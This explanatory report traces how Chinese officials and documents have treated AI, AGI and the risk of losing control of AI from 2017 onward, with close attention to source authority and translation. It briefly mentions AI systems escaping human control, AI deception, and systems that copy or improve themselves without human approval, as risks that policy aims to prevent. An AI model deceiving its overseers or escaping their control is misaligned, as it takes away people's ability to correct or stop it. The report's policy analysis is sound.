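# China's AI strategy and the risk of losing control of AI: how Chinese officials discuss AGI, 2017 to 2026

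## How Chinese AI policy is made and worded

China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the plans, laws, technical standards and speeches through which the Communist Party and the government it directs promote the technology and try to control it. AI became a concern of the top leadership in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. Officials were then thinking of face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, but by 2026 they were also writing about machines that might escape human control.

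Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Loss of control, in Chinese *shikong* (失控), is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It comes in degrees, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes mere deviation from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. Official Chinese usage can be looser. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, quote an official safety framework on "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The danger there is that terrorists could get this knowledge from a chatbot, which can happen while the AI system itself remains under human control.

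A country that builds more capable AI before its rivals may gain an economic and military advantage, but developers in a hurry have less time to test and fix their systems, which raises the chance that somebody builds an AI nobody can stop. Chinese leaders have addressed both concerns. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, has urged the country to "seize the window of opportunity" in technology, according to Kyle Chan in *What to look out for at this year’s meeting of China’s legislature* (Czin and Pearson, 2026), a collection of comments by China scholars from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In March 2026 the industry minister told a press conference that AI must "remain under the control of people", according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

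The speed of AI development depends on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, have threatened its supply of compute since October 2022. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, judge the early effect modest, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. This was not yet clear in late 2022, when the controls seemed to threaten the survival of Chinese AI. Several leading Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A province can build on such a model for a fraction of what it would cost to train its own, but neither the developer nor a regulator can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

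### Who speaks, and with what authority

The weight of an official text depends on the rank of the body that issues it. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, proposed this rule, and *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* (Swaine, 2012) used it to sort Chinese reactions to the Obama administration's turn toward Asia. Statements in the name of the government or the Party ranked highest, followed by foreign ministry statements, statements by the ministry's spokespersons, and its daily press briefings. Among newspapers, editorials in *People's Daily* carried the most weight because the paper belongs to the Party's Central Committee.

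Swaine found only a handful of authoritative statements, most of them mild. He also found about a hundred less authoritative articles in Party, military and state media, many of them far more critical of Washington. A reader who took these articles for policy would have misjudged how strongly Beijing was willing to criticize the United States in public.

Applying Miller's rule to AI gives roughly the order below, which is separate from legal force. A speech by Xi can redirect whole ministries without creating a legal duty for any company, while a regulator's notice can keep a product off the market.

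| Source | Who stands behind it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches, summaries of Politburo meetings | The Party's top leadership | Political direction for all officials |
| Five-year plans | Party leadership, State Council and legislature | Lower-level plans must conform |
| State Council plans and opinions | The cabinet | Instructions to ministries and provinces |
| Ministry and regulator rules | One or more ministries | Legal duties for companies |
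| Foreign ministry statements and briefings | The ministry, on the government's behalf | Official position, no domestic duties |
| Frameworks from standards committees | Experts under a regulator's guidance | Advice, until a regulator builds on it |
| *Qiushi* and *People's Daily* | The Central Committee's own press | Signal, stronger or weaker with the signature |
| *Global Times* | A commercial paper under *People's Daily* | None |

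The Politburo, the 24-member body near the top of the Party, holds "collective study sessions" where an outside academic or government expert leads a discussion. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese documents, treats the choice of topic as an important sign of what the leadership cares about.

Xi does not decide every detail of AI policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that experts and companies shape it too, and the history of China's rules on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) supports this. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, published a draft that would have required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of all training data and output, which no chatbot maker could have done. Scholars held roundtables and proposed softer wording, and the search company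 Baidu lobbied quietly. According to Singer and Sheehan, the final version of July 2023 reflected many of the experts' suggestions.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, signed that final version second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Chinese officials treat the order of signatures as one measure of influence. The NDRC is responsible for economic growth and also oversees compute infrastructure. Its rise gave an advocate for growth a prominent role alongside the CAC, whose main concern had been control of information.

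Other ministries have narrower roles. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with manufacturers and software firms. The foreign ministry presents China's position abroad. Its spokespeople's answers to journalists are official, but they rank lowest on Swaine's list of authoritative statements. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, issues public warnings about espionage and technology. These warnings show what the service fears, or wants the public to fear, but they place no duty on developers.

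Five-year plans have a firmer legal basis. On 12 March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved both the plan for 2026 to 2030 and a law on how officials draw up and carry out such plans, as Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reports. Under the law, the Party leadership issues recommendations, the NDRC heads the drafting, and the State Council must obtain the leadership's consent before it sends the draft to the legislature. Writing in the Brookings collection shortly before the vote, Changhao Wei knew of no existing statute that gave the central leadership such specific procedural tasks. Zhou Guangquan, a senior legislator cited in China Policy's *Two Sessions*, argues that the law strictly subordinates local and sectoral plans to the national one.

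How much a plan requires still depends on its verbs. The 2026 plan calls for "exploring" paths to general AI, a requirement so loose that a province could hardly fail to meet it.

### What binds and what only signals

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issues most of the binding rules. It has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022, synthetic media such as deepfakes since January 2023, and generative AI since the July 2023 measures. Since September 2025, its rules have also required labels on AI-generated content. Developers must file a model with the regulator before launch, and Singer and Sheehan count 238 generative AI services filed in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Even binding rules contain unenforceable phrases, such as the demand that platforms "actively transmit positive energy".

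A policy signal can move money before any rule exists. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan described AI Plus, the drive to use AI across the economy, as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that assigned no tasks to particular ministries. Liaoning province had already responded by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. The State Council did not set out the full policy until that August.

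Safety guidance takes a slower route and comes mainly from TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer stress that the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, with editions in 2024, 2025 and 2026, is not binding, but add that China tends to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Within four months of the first edition, TC260 drafted a map of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence while holding back from new binding law.

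Topics can also be dropped between drafts. An early draft of TC260's safety requirements for generative AI mentioned long-term risks, including AI deception and the production of biological weapons. The first draft of the more authoritative national standard based on those requirements omitted these risks. When the final standard appeared, CSET's translators at Georgetown University doubted in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* that regulators could enforce its stricter parts amid "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI firms.

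Press reports blur these differences. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which announced the third edition's release on 14 September 2026, names TC260 as the issuer. Two days later, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credited it to "the Chinese government". That makes expert guidance look like a cabinet decision, and foreign readers who rely on the English-language press will easily repeat the mistake.

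The Party's publications are not legally binding, but they are influential. *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, publishes Xi's speeches alongside essays by others. One essay, in November 2026, raised the possibility that AI could threaten human survival. The authority of such an essay depends partly on who signed it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) ranks articles by individual scholars or Party members below anything a committee has written or approved.

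*Global Times* is the least authoritative of these sources, though foreign reporters often quote it. After Donald Trump spoke by telephone with Taiwan's president in 2016, *The Guardian* based a headline about taking the island by force on a *Global Times* editorial. Miller objects that the paper is a commercial venture and does not represent its owner, *People's Daily*. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that such outlets show which domestic pressures the government permits and the limits of acceptable debate. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* adds that propaganda officials have used the paper to send deliberately vague signals. A *Global Times* editorial on an AI race is therefore poor evidence of what Beijing has decided, though it does indicate what Beijing lets people argue.

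### Three problems of translation

The usual Chinese phrase for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), need not mean AGI. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* gives "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as alternative translations. The choice of translation changes the meaning of 重视通用人工智能发展, a phrase from a Politburo meeting in April 2023. The leaders may have resolved to "attach importance to developing AGI", which would make human-level machines a national concern, or to "attach importance to developing general-purpose AI", which would mean backing the kind of large model behind ChatGPT, which had appeared five months earlier.

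The evidence on what the term means is mixed. Within weeks, Beijing's city government issued measures using the same term, and most of them dealt with computing power, data and research for large models. But *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is well beyond what the chatbots of 2023 could do. "General AI" is therefore the most neutral English translation.

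The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), Zhao (2026), a researcher at Wuhan University, says safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm that outside threats do to the system. For example, a self-driving car has a safety problem if it misjudges a pedestrian in fog and a security problem if a hacker takes it over, which may also make it unsafe. Chinese engineers know the difference, but they have to work out from context each time which meaning is intended. Zhao proposes a separate word, *anbao* (安保), for security.

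Official translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" when translating 安全. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses both on its cover, with "safety" in the English title and "security" in the committee's name. CSET's translators chose between the words case by case when working on a draft Chinese AI law. The choice especially affects the meaning of claims about control. One of the framework's guiding principles is to ensure that AI is 安全可控. Translated as "safe and controllable", this describes AI that will not escape the control of the people in charge of it, but "secure and controllable" could equally describe AI that foreign hackers cannot tamper with.

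*Anquan* also has a political sense that neither "safety" nor "security" conveys. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines the standard that generative AI services must meet, which requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" come first in the standard's list of 31 risks. The project warns Western researchers against assuming that Chinese officials who talk about AI safety share their worries, and it names Sheehan and Singer among the optimists. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Sheehan and Singer themselves identify control of political content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules up to 2025. The growing attention to loss of control that they describe comes from the framework, which is not binding. An official promise of *anquan* may therefore concern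 political content, loss of control or another danger, and it may not oblige anyone to act.

The Party's standing formula 统筹发展和安全, "coordinating development and security", presents the same difficulty and a further one. It means pursuing both at once under a single plan. Translators sometimes write "balancing development and safety", which wrongly suggests that officials accept slower progress in return for fewer accidents. Because "security" includes the strength of the state, falling behind can itself count as a danger. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan drew that conclusion in the title of an analysis of the generative AI rules, using a phrase common in Party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

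The formula also does not specify which goal takes priority when the two conflict. In a single sentence, TC260's 2026 framework puts development and security on an equal footing (并重), makes AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and calls preventing risk both the starting point and the goal. An official could cite that sentence to support almost any decision. Sheehan and Singer judged that, as of October 2025, China gave more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

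## 2017 to 2024: from a plan to lead in AI to the first official warnings

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. AI was already fashionable in China. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes flashy conferences in the leading cities, self-driving projects at mid-sized technology firms and Shanghai metro advertisements for English lessons taught by AI. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) places the plan in the aftermath of that match.

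The cabinet set targets for three dates:

| Year | Standing in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels abroad | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of AI laws; capacity to assess and control AI security |
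| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws, norms and policies |

Foreign readers mostly know the 2030 target from *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), which says China would become "the world's primary AI innovation center". The Chinese adjective, 主要 (*zhuyao*), can mean "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "a" from "the", so "a major world centre for AI innovation" is also a fair translation. Under either translation the plan aims for leadership, since the same sentence says China's AI will reach a world-leading level overall. It is less certain that Beijing set itself a date for becoming the single leading country.

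The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote that the major developed countries were trying to take control of it. It said China had to build a "first-mover advantage", but admitted that the country lacked major original results and lagged well behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

The plan also covers control. In one sentence, the cabinet called for China to lead in theory, occupy the commanding heights in technology and keep applications "secure and controllable". A separate chapter of the Chinese text is about safety regulation and assessment. There the cabinet asked for early-warning mechanisms, test platforms and supervision of algorithms from design to use. Officials were to watch the effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The chapter does not describe a machine that resists correction.

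The plan comes closest to that idea in its chapter on law, which lists "robot alienation" (机器人异化) among the problems that countries should study together. In Marxism, alienation occurs when people's own creations come to dominate them, so the drafters may have had runaway machines in mind, but they did not define the phrase.

In 2018 Xi told the Politburo in general terms that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Later documents were more explicit, though they came from lower-ranking bodies. In 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published principles for AI governance, in which it called for continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, the same committee issued a code of ethics requiring that people be able to halt an AI system at any time and that AI always remain under human control.

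### Did the 2017 plan make AGI a goal?

The dispute is about the phrase 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. It occurs once in the plan, in a box that lists eight areas of basic theory for researchers. The entry on big-data intelligence ends with 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which Chan translates as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories".

Matthew Johnson treats the phrase as proof of early intent. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025), he cites this line of the plan to argue that what the Party calls "frontier" AI has always included AGI. A widely cited article argues instead that the plan contained no goal of building AGI and that "general-purpose AI" is the better translation. Chan keeps "AGI" in his translation but points out that the plan mentions it only in passing.

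The history of the term supports Johnson. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown's CSET, discussed it with Kuo in the interview *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, popularized "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 as the Chinese name for the same concept. Hannas and Chang say that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. This is good evidence of how Chinese researchers use the term, but weaker evidence of what it means in a cabinet plan that never uses the English abbreviation. Their colleagues don't all consider the question settled either. A translator's note from CSET gives both meanings, and the translator chose "general purpose AI"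 in that document.

There is a third reading, which neither side emphasizes: 通用, "general" or "common", may describe the mathematical models and not the intelligence. Creemers and his co-translators seem to have read it that way, since they wrote "common AI data models and theories" ("data" is a slip for "mathematical"). Elsewhere in the same box, the plan calls for 通用 paradigms and models for swarm intelligence, where the word plainly means "widely applicable". It has a similar sense in the plan's references to general-purpose chips and to common standards for military and civilian AI. On this reading, the line calls for mathematics that works across many kinds of AI, and the plan does not mention general AI.

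Even if 通用人工智能 does mean AGI here, the State Council made it one research topic among dozens, and none of the plan's targets for 2020, 2025 or 2030 refers to general AI. The plan does aim for a form of intelligence whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but this is "hybrid" intelligence, and the accompanying research list specifies a human in the loop.

The spending also supports this. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate on whether China is racing to AGI, the sceptic recalls that the state's AI "megaproject" cost about $300 million and funded dozens of small research projects.

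### ChatGPT and the Politburo meeting of April 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Chinese academics soon asked for state help to match it. On 12 April 2023, Zhang, a mathematics professor at Peking University, warned that general AI needed so much computing power and data that independent developers would feel unable to take part. He wanted the state to build a large public platform to provide both, and added that a country of China's size had to have people who were really making general AI models (Zhang 2023).

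Sixteen days later the Politburo discussed the subject at a meeting on the economy. Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) is mostly about the recovery from COVID-19 and the state of economic work, with one sentence on AI: officials should attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. Heide, writing for GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy, found that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI, and that the 2017 plan and its successors had rarely mentioned general systems.

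Observers emphasized different parts of the sentence. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported that China's leaders had made their concerns about AGI public, while Heide emphasized the new support for development. The Chinese sentence uses the same verb, 重视 ("attach importance to"), for both development and risk, so its wording does not give either more weight. It also does not name the risks. The leaders may have meant job losses, chatbots that discuss forbidden political subjects, or something more serious.

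Party media usually explain terse announcements like this one, and *People's Daily* did so a couple of months later. Its article contrasted "specialized" AI, which performs one set task, with general AI, which can take in text, images and speech and apply what it has learned to new problems. ChinaTalk's sceptic and Chan both cite the article as evidence that the Politburo meant something more mundane than human-level machines. But the passage Chan quotes only partly supports that reading. It says general AI is "also known as strong AI", a common term for human-level AI, and can generalize as people do. Its example, however, is close to the models companies were already building in 2023. The author apparently saw no sharp line between a versatile chatbot and AGI, and the leadership may not have drawn one either.

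Provincial advisers linked the term directly to ChatGPT. In the journal article *基于ChatGPT的通用人工智能发展情况及对广东的启示* (roughly, "The development of general AI based on ChatGPT and its lessons for Guangdong"), Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reviewed the new chatbots and recommended how the province could develop its own general AI. Three of the four worked for a Guangdong institute of scientific information. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, told a Beijing conference in the summer of 2023 that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*.

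Heide bases his analysis of the local response on two documents from Beijing's city government. Beijing matters more than most cities here, because many of the country's leading AI companies and institutes are there. The city planned to:

- pool and subsidize computing power through a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud company and a Beijing supercomputing centre, with priority for local model developers;
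- gather training data through nine founding "data partners", a trading platform and a crowdsourcing scheme for labelling;
- fund research on reasoning, on AI agents and on alternatives to the dominant way of building models;
- encourage independent non-profit bodies to test models, and require security assessments of any model capable of "social mobilisation", meaning that it could sway public opinion on a large scale.

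The city also wanted more research on "intent alignment", which means getting an AI system to do what its users intend. Heide found it notable that a Chinese city had taken up this problem, which Western laboratories treat as central to AI safety. He concluded that Chinese policy, both national and local, had clearly shifted toward the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind.

These documents provide good evidence of a shift toward large models, but less evidence of a shift toward human-level machines. Chan notes that Beijing's measures hardly differ from ordinary AI policy and describe no radical transformation of society. Anhui and Guangdong also announced programmes, and ChinaTalk's believer notes that local roadmaps went beyond language models to include brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning. The sceptic replies that the details concern health care, government services, city management and self-driving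 cars.

A funding round run by the national industry ministry better supports the sceptic's view. The ministry made general AI a focus of the round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse, and the projects it described aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025. American companies were then building clusters of about 100,000. A ministry that expected to reach AGI soon by training ever larger models would have set a much higher target.

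### Scarce compute and the American chip rules

Beijing's officials worried about compute. One of the two city documents calls the need for it "urgent" (紧迫), and the city planned to use capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Heide inferred that American export controls were the reason for the urgency and were obstructing the new policy only months after it began.

The inference is reasonable but goes further than the evidence, since Heide quotes no official who blamed Washington. The October 2022 rules barred sales of Nvidia's best AI training chips, the A100 and H100, but Nvidia designed compliant chips for China. One of these, the A800, was much the same as the A100 but connected to other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Chinese firms could therefore still buy capable hardware when Beijing published its plans. They wanted far more of it than before because ChatGPT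 had set off a rush to train large models, and that alone could have produced a shortage. Zhang complained in April about developers who could not afford the necessary scale, a problem that would have existed without any controls.

ChinaTalk's sceptic cites a later estimate that China had more than a million new AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000. The chips were spread over many small data centres, a good number of which were underused. The sceptic argues that poor allocation held Chinese developers back at least as much as American policy did. The believer answers that China would have built large clusters if it had been able to buy the best chips. The two explanations are compatible, because a country can lack the best chips and also scatter the ones it has.

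The controls probably did more to change how Chinese leaders thought about dependence than to slow Chinese laboratories in the first year. The 2017 plan had already listed high-end chips as a weakness, and now a foreign government was exploiting it. In 2024 the state put $47 billion into the third round of its semiconductor investment fund. ChinaTalk's sceptic observes that this does not show Beijing wanted the chips for AGI, because ordinary economic and military reasons would justify the same sum. American motives were more openly about AGI. According to Chan, Biden administration officials feared that China would upset the balance of power if it reached AGI first, and this fear became a key rationale for the controls.

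### Human control in official statements, 2023 and 2024

While local governments looked for chips, some of China's best-known scientists were warning that AI could be disastrous. On 30 May 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission on the same day, so the statement is very unlikely to have influenced it. The commission called for what Heide translates as "a raised level of AI safety governance". "Security" is probably a better translation of *anquan* here, because the full Chinese phrase couples AI with online data and the commission deals with threats to the state.

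In July the scientists' and the government's arguments came closer together. Zeng, who did not speak for the government, told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. At the same meeting China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said on the government's behalf that people must keep the ability to stop AI at critical moments.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure. He gave it one sentence in his speech, about dialogue and the healthy, orderly and secure development of AI. The text that the government published uses stronger language. Under it, developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). That last clause repeats the 2021 ethics code almost character for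 character. Wording that experts had written for a code little read outside the field was now in a document that Xi presented to foreign leaders.

The initiative also addresses access to technology. It insists that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it objects to "technological monopolies" and to coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. It does not name the United States, but Washington had tightened its chip rules the day before its release, closing the loophole through which Nvidia had sold the A800. The Chinese text must have been largely finished by then, but its complaint also applied to the new rules. After this, China's international statements on AI risk usually included a demand that other countries stop restricting its development.

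Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had spoken of a new industrial revolution, led China's delegation to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. China signed the summit's declaration on 1 November along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, "even catastrophic" harm through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. Nothing in the October initiative was as specific about catastrophic harm. But China was accepting a British text, which is a weaker commitment than one that Chinese officials draft. In his speech Wu repeated that countries of any size had equal rights to develop and use AI.

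The declaration has no enforcement mechanism, so signing it obliged China to do very little. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed to work with companies on testing new models before release. China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not join the ministers' statement there.

Chinese scientists went further than their government. In the month before the Bletchley summit, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed a call for tighter controls with Zhang Ya-Qin and Western colleagues. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, he and other researchers from China and the West proposed "red lines" for AI development. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

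It is hard to tell how far these scientists changed the leadership's mind. Yao has standing with Xi, who wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his work, but the letter was about teaching and research, and no public document attributes a decision to a scientist's warning. There is stronger evidence for the influence of ChatGPT, which explains why the Politburo took up general AI when it did. Officials such as Wu said openly how impressed they were by it. The scientists more likely supplied the vocabulary after the leaders had started paying attention.

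The Party's most authoritative statement of the period came in July 2024, at the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets the direction of economic reform. The Committee adopted a long decision that includes a twelve-character instruction to "establish an AI safety oversight system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The instruction is in the part on national security, in a paragraph on public safety that also covers disasters, industrial accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards. The word 安全 can mean "safety" or "security", and these topics suggest "safety", although the clause shares its sentence with one on cybersecurity, which suggests "security".

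In 2024 the Central Committee called for nearly the same thing as the State Council had in 2017, when it headed the safety chapter of its AI plan 建立人工智能安全监管和评估体系, "establish an AI safety oversight and assessment system". The call now came from a higher-ranking body and, to some extent, for a different reason. In a study guide for officials, the Party told them to abandon unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety, which favored safety more clearly than the usual formula of coordinating the two goals.

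The Central Committee did not say which ministry should run the oversight system, whether it would need a law, or which dangers it should cover. TC260 partly answered the last question in September 2024 with the first edition of its Safety Governance Framework. In November, Xi agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

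## 2025: DeepSeek, the Politburo's study session and AI Plus

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up with ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It performed about as well as o1, a similar model from OpenAI, and anyone could download its weights. Chinese developers had spent two years trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Singer and Sheehan think R1's success surprised China's leaders and gave them new confidence in the country's AI companies.

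Premier Li Qiang's meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is weaker evidence for this change than many people think. Within hours of R1's release, Liang was in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, where Li was collecting opinions on the draft of his annual Government Work Report. According to Geopolitechs, no other guest came from a company that makes large language models. But Li's office must have invited Liang before it could know how the world would receive R1. Officials had probably noticed DeepSeek's previous model, which came out in December.

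R1 was already famous when Xi met a group of entrepreneurs on 17 February. Analysts called the meeting a "symbolic" end to the crackdown on technology companies, although regulators had in practice stopped years before (Fortune, 2025). Liang attended but did not speak. The six executives who spoke ran Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the agricultural group New Hope, a chip company, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate concludes that the leadership cared more about hardware than about language models. The believer answers that Huawei designs China's AI chips, so its place of honour may have had much to do with AI.

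According to *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025), Li Qiang's finished report in March was the first such report to mention large models. It called for their "extensive application", alongside AI phones, smart cars and robots. ChinaTalk's sceptic thinks that if Liang had hoped to persuade the premier to support building AGI, which is DeepSeek's stated aim, he failed. The head of MiniMax attended the premier's symposium in January 2026, only the second person from an AI company to do so, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

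### The rush to install an open model

R1's effect on officials was more visible in state bodies' adoption of the model than in whom officials met. Until then, according to Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025), the best models were either foreign-controlled or closed, which made them risky or expensive for state bodies. A state company could run R1 on its own machines without sending data to an outside developer. By late February, at least six large state energy companies, including Sinopec and PetroChina, had done so, according to Li's *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* (2025).

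Local governments were just as quick. In Shenzhen, Longgang district connected R1 to systems serving more than 20,000 civil servants, and Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees", according to Shenzhen Government Online. Leaders in several cities, including Zhengzhou, told their staff to use DeepSeek when making decisions. Bangkok Post's *Chinese officials told to use DeepSeek AI to help make decisions* describes this as the first time officials had received such encouragement to adopt a particular technology.

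Thome cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. The phrase covers fairly modest uses. Guiyang, for example, began with a chatbot for questions about city services, a complaints hotline and a system for dispatching emergency crews. The central government had not announced whether it would use DeepSeek itself, so local governments were acting on a signal from above rather than an order.

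Singer and Sheehan find that state companies and indebted local governments led the rush, not private investors. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Provincial officials wanted to attract investment and look competent, and they had bought AI for similar reasons after the 2017 plan. The number of installations in early 2025 therefore reflects their eagerness more than the technology's usefulness.

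The government soon gave open-weight models formal backing. In August 2025 the State Council called for internationally influential open-source projects and encouraged universities to count students' contributions toward course credits. Open models saved provinces money and were also useful in diplomacy. ChinaTalk suggests that Xi may have had models like R1 in mind when he described AI as an "international public good", because a programmer in Indonesia can download R1 and build on it. The State Council did not discuss the problem of recalling such models once they are released.

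### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, and ChinaTalk identifies him as head of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. When the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, asked him about AI after the speech, Ding replied that China would not blindly follow trends or engage in "unrestrained international competition".

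That wording is from an unofficial translation by Geopolitechs. The official English version, in the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), uses the phrase "excessive international competition". In both versions, Ding rejected a certain manner of competing but left China free to compete in other ways.

He also compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver cannot confidently press the accelerator without working brakes. In this comparison, safety is a condition for developing AI quickly, and there is no reason to slow down once the safeguards work. Ding said that China already had robust regulation and was confident of managing the technology. He was more worried about disorderly competition between countries, which he said would become a "gray rhino", a large danger in plain view that people ignore.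 He wanted the United Nations to take the central role in making rules.

ChinaTalk's sceptic cites the remark as evidence that Beijing does not think of itself as racing. The believer dismisses it as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington. Ding had good reason to sound moderate before a foreign audience, and the remark alone proves little. However, he also told Schwab that China wanted AI for economic transition, modernization and better lives for its people, and the government's later domestic policy had much the same aims. In April 2026 he was still combining the two themes, stressing both self-reliance and open cooperation at a domestic technology summit in Fuzhou, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026).

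### The Politburo's study session of April 2025

Xi spoke about AI at greater length on 25 April 2025, when the Politburo held its first study session on the subject since October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Such sessions take months to prepare, with as many as three rehearsals. ChinaTalk therefore dates the start of preparations to January and names DeepSeek as the obvious reason for choosing AI. This is plausible, but no official has confirmed it.

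Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is the public record of what Xi said. On self-reliance, he told officials to "face disparities head-on" and to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, where China depended on foreigners. He said China needed breakthroughs there and in basic theory to "win superiority" in AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes this as a direct response to American chip controls and to a growing sense in Beijing that Washington wanted to reach AGI first and use it against China.

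Xi listed China's strengths in applying AI as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, a huge market and many uses for the technology. He wanted companies to lead innovation, with help from tax policy, government purchasing and shared data. ChinaTalk notes that "application-orientation" was now in the headline, whereas similar ideas had been much less prominent in 2018.

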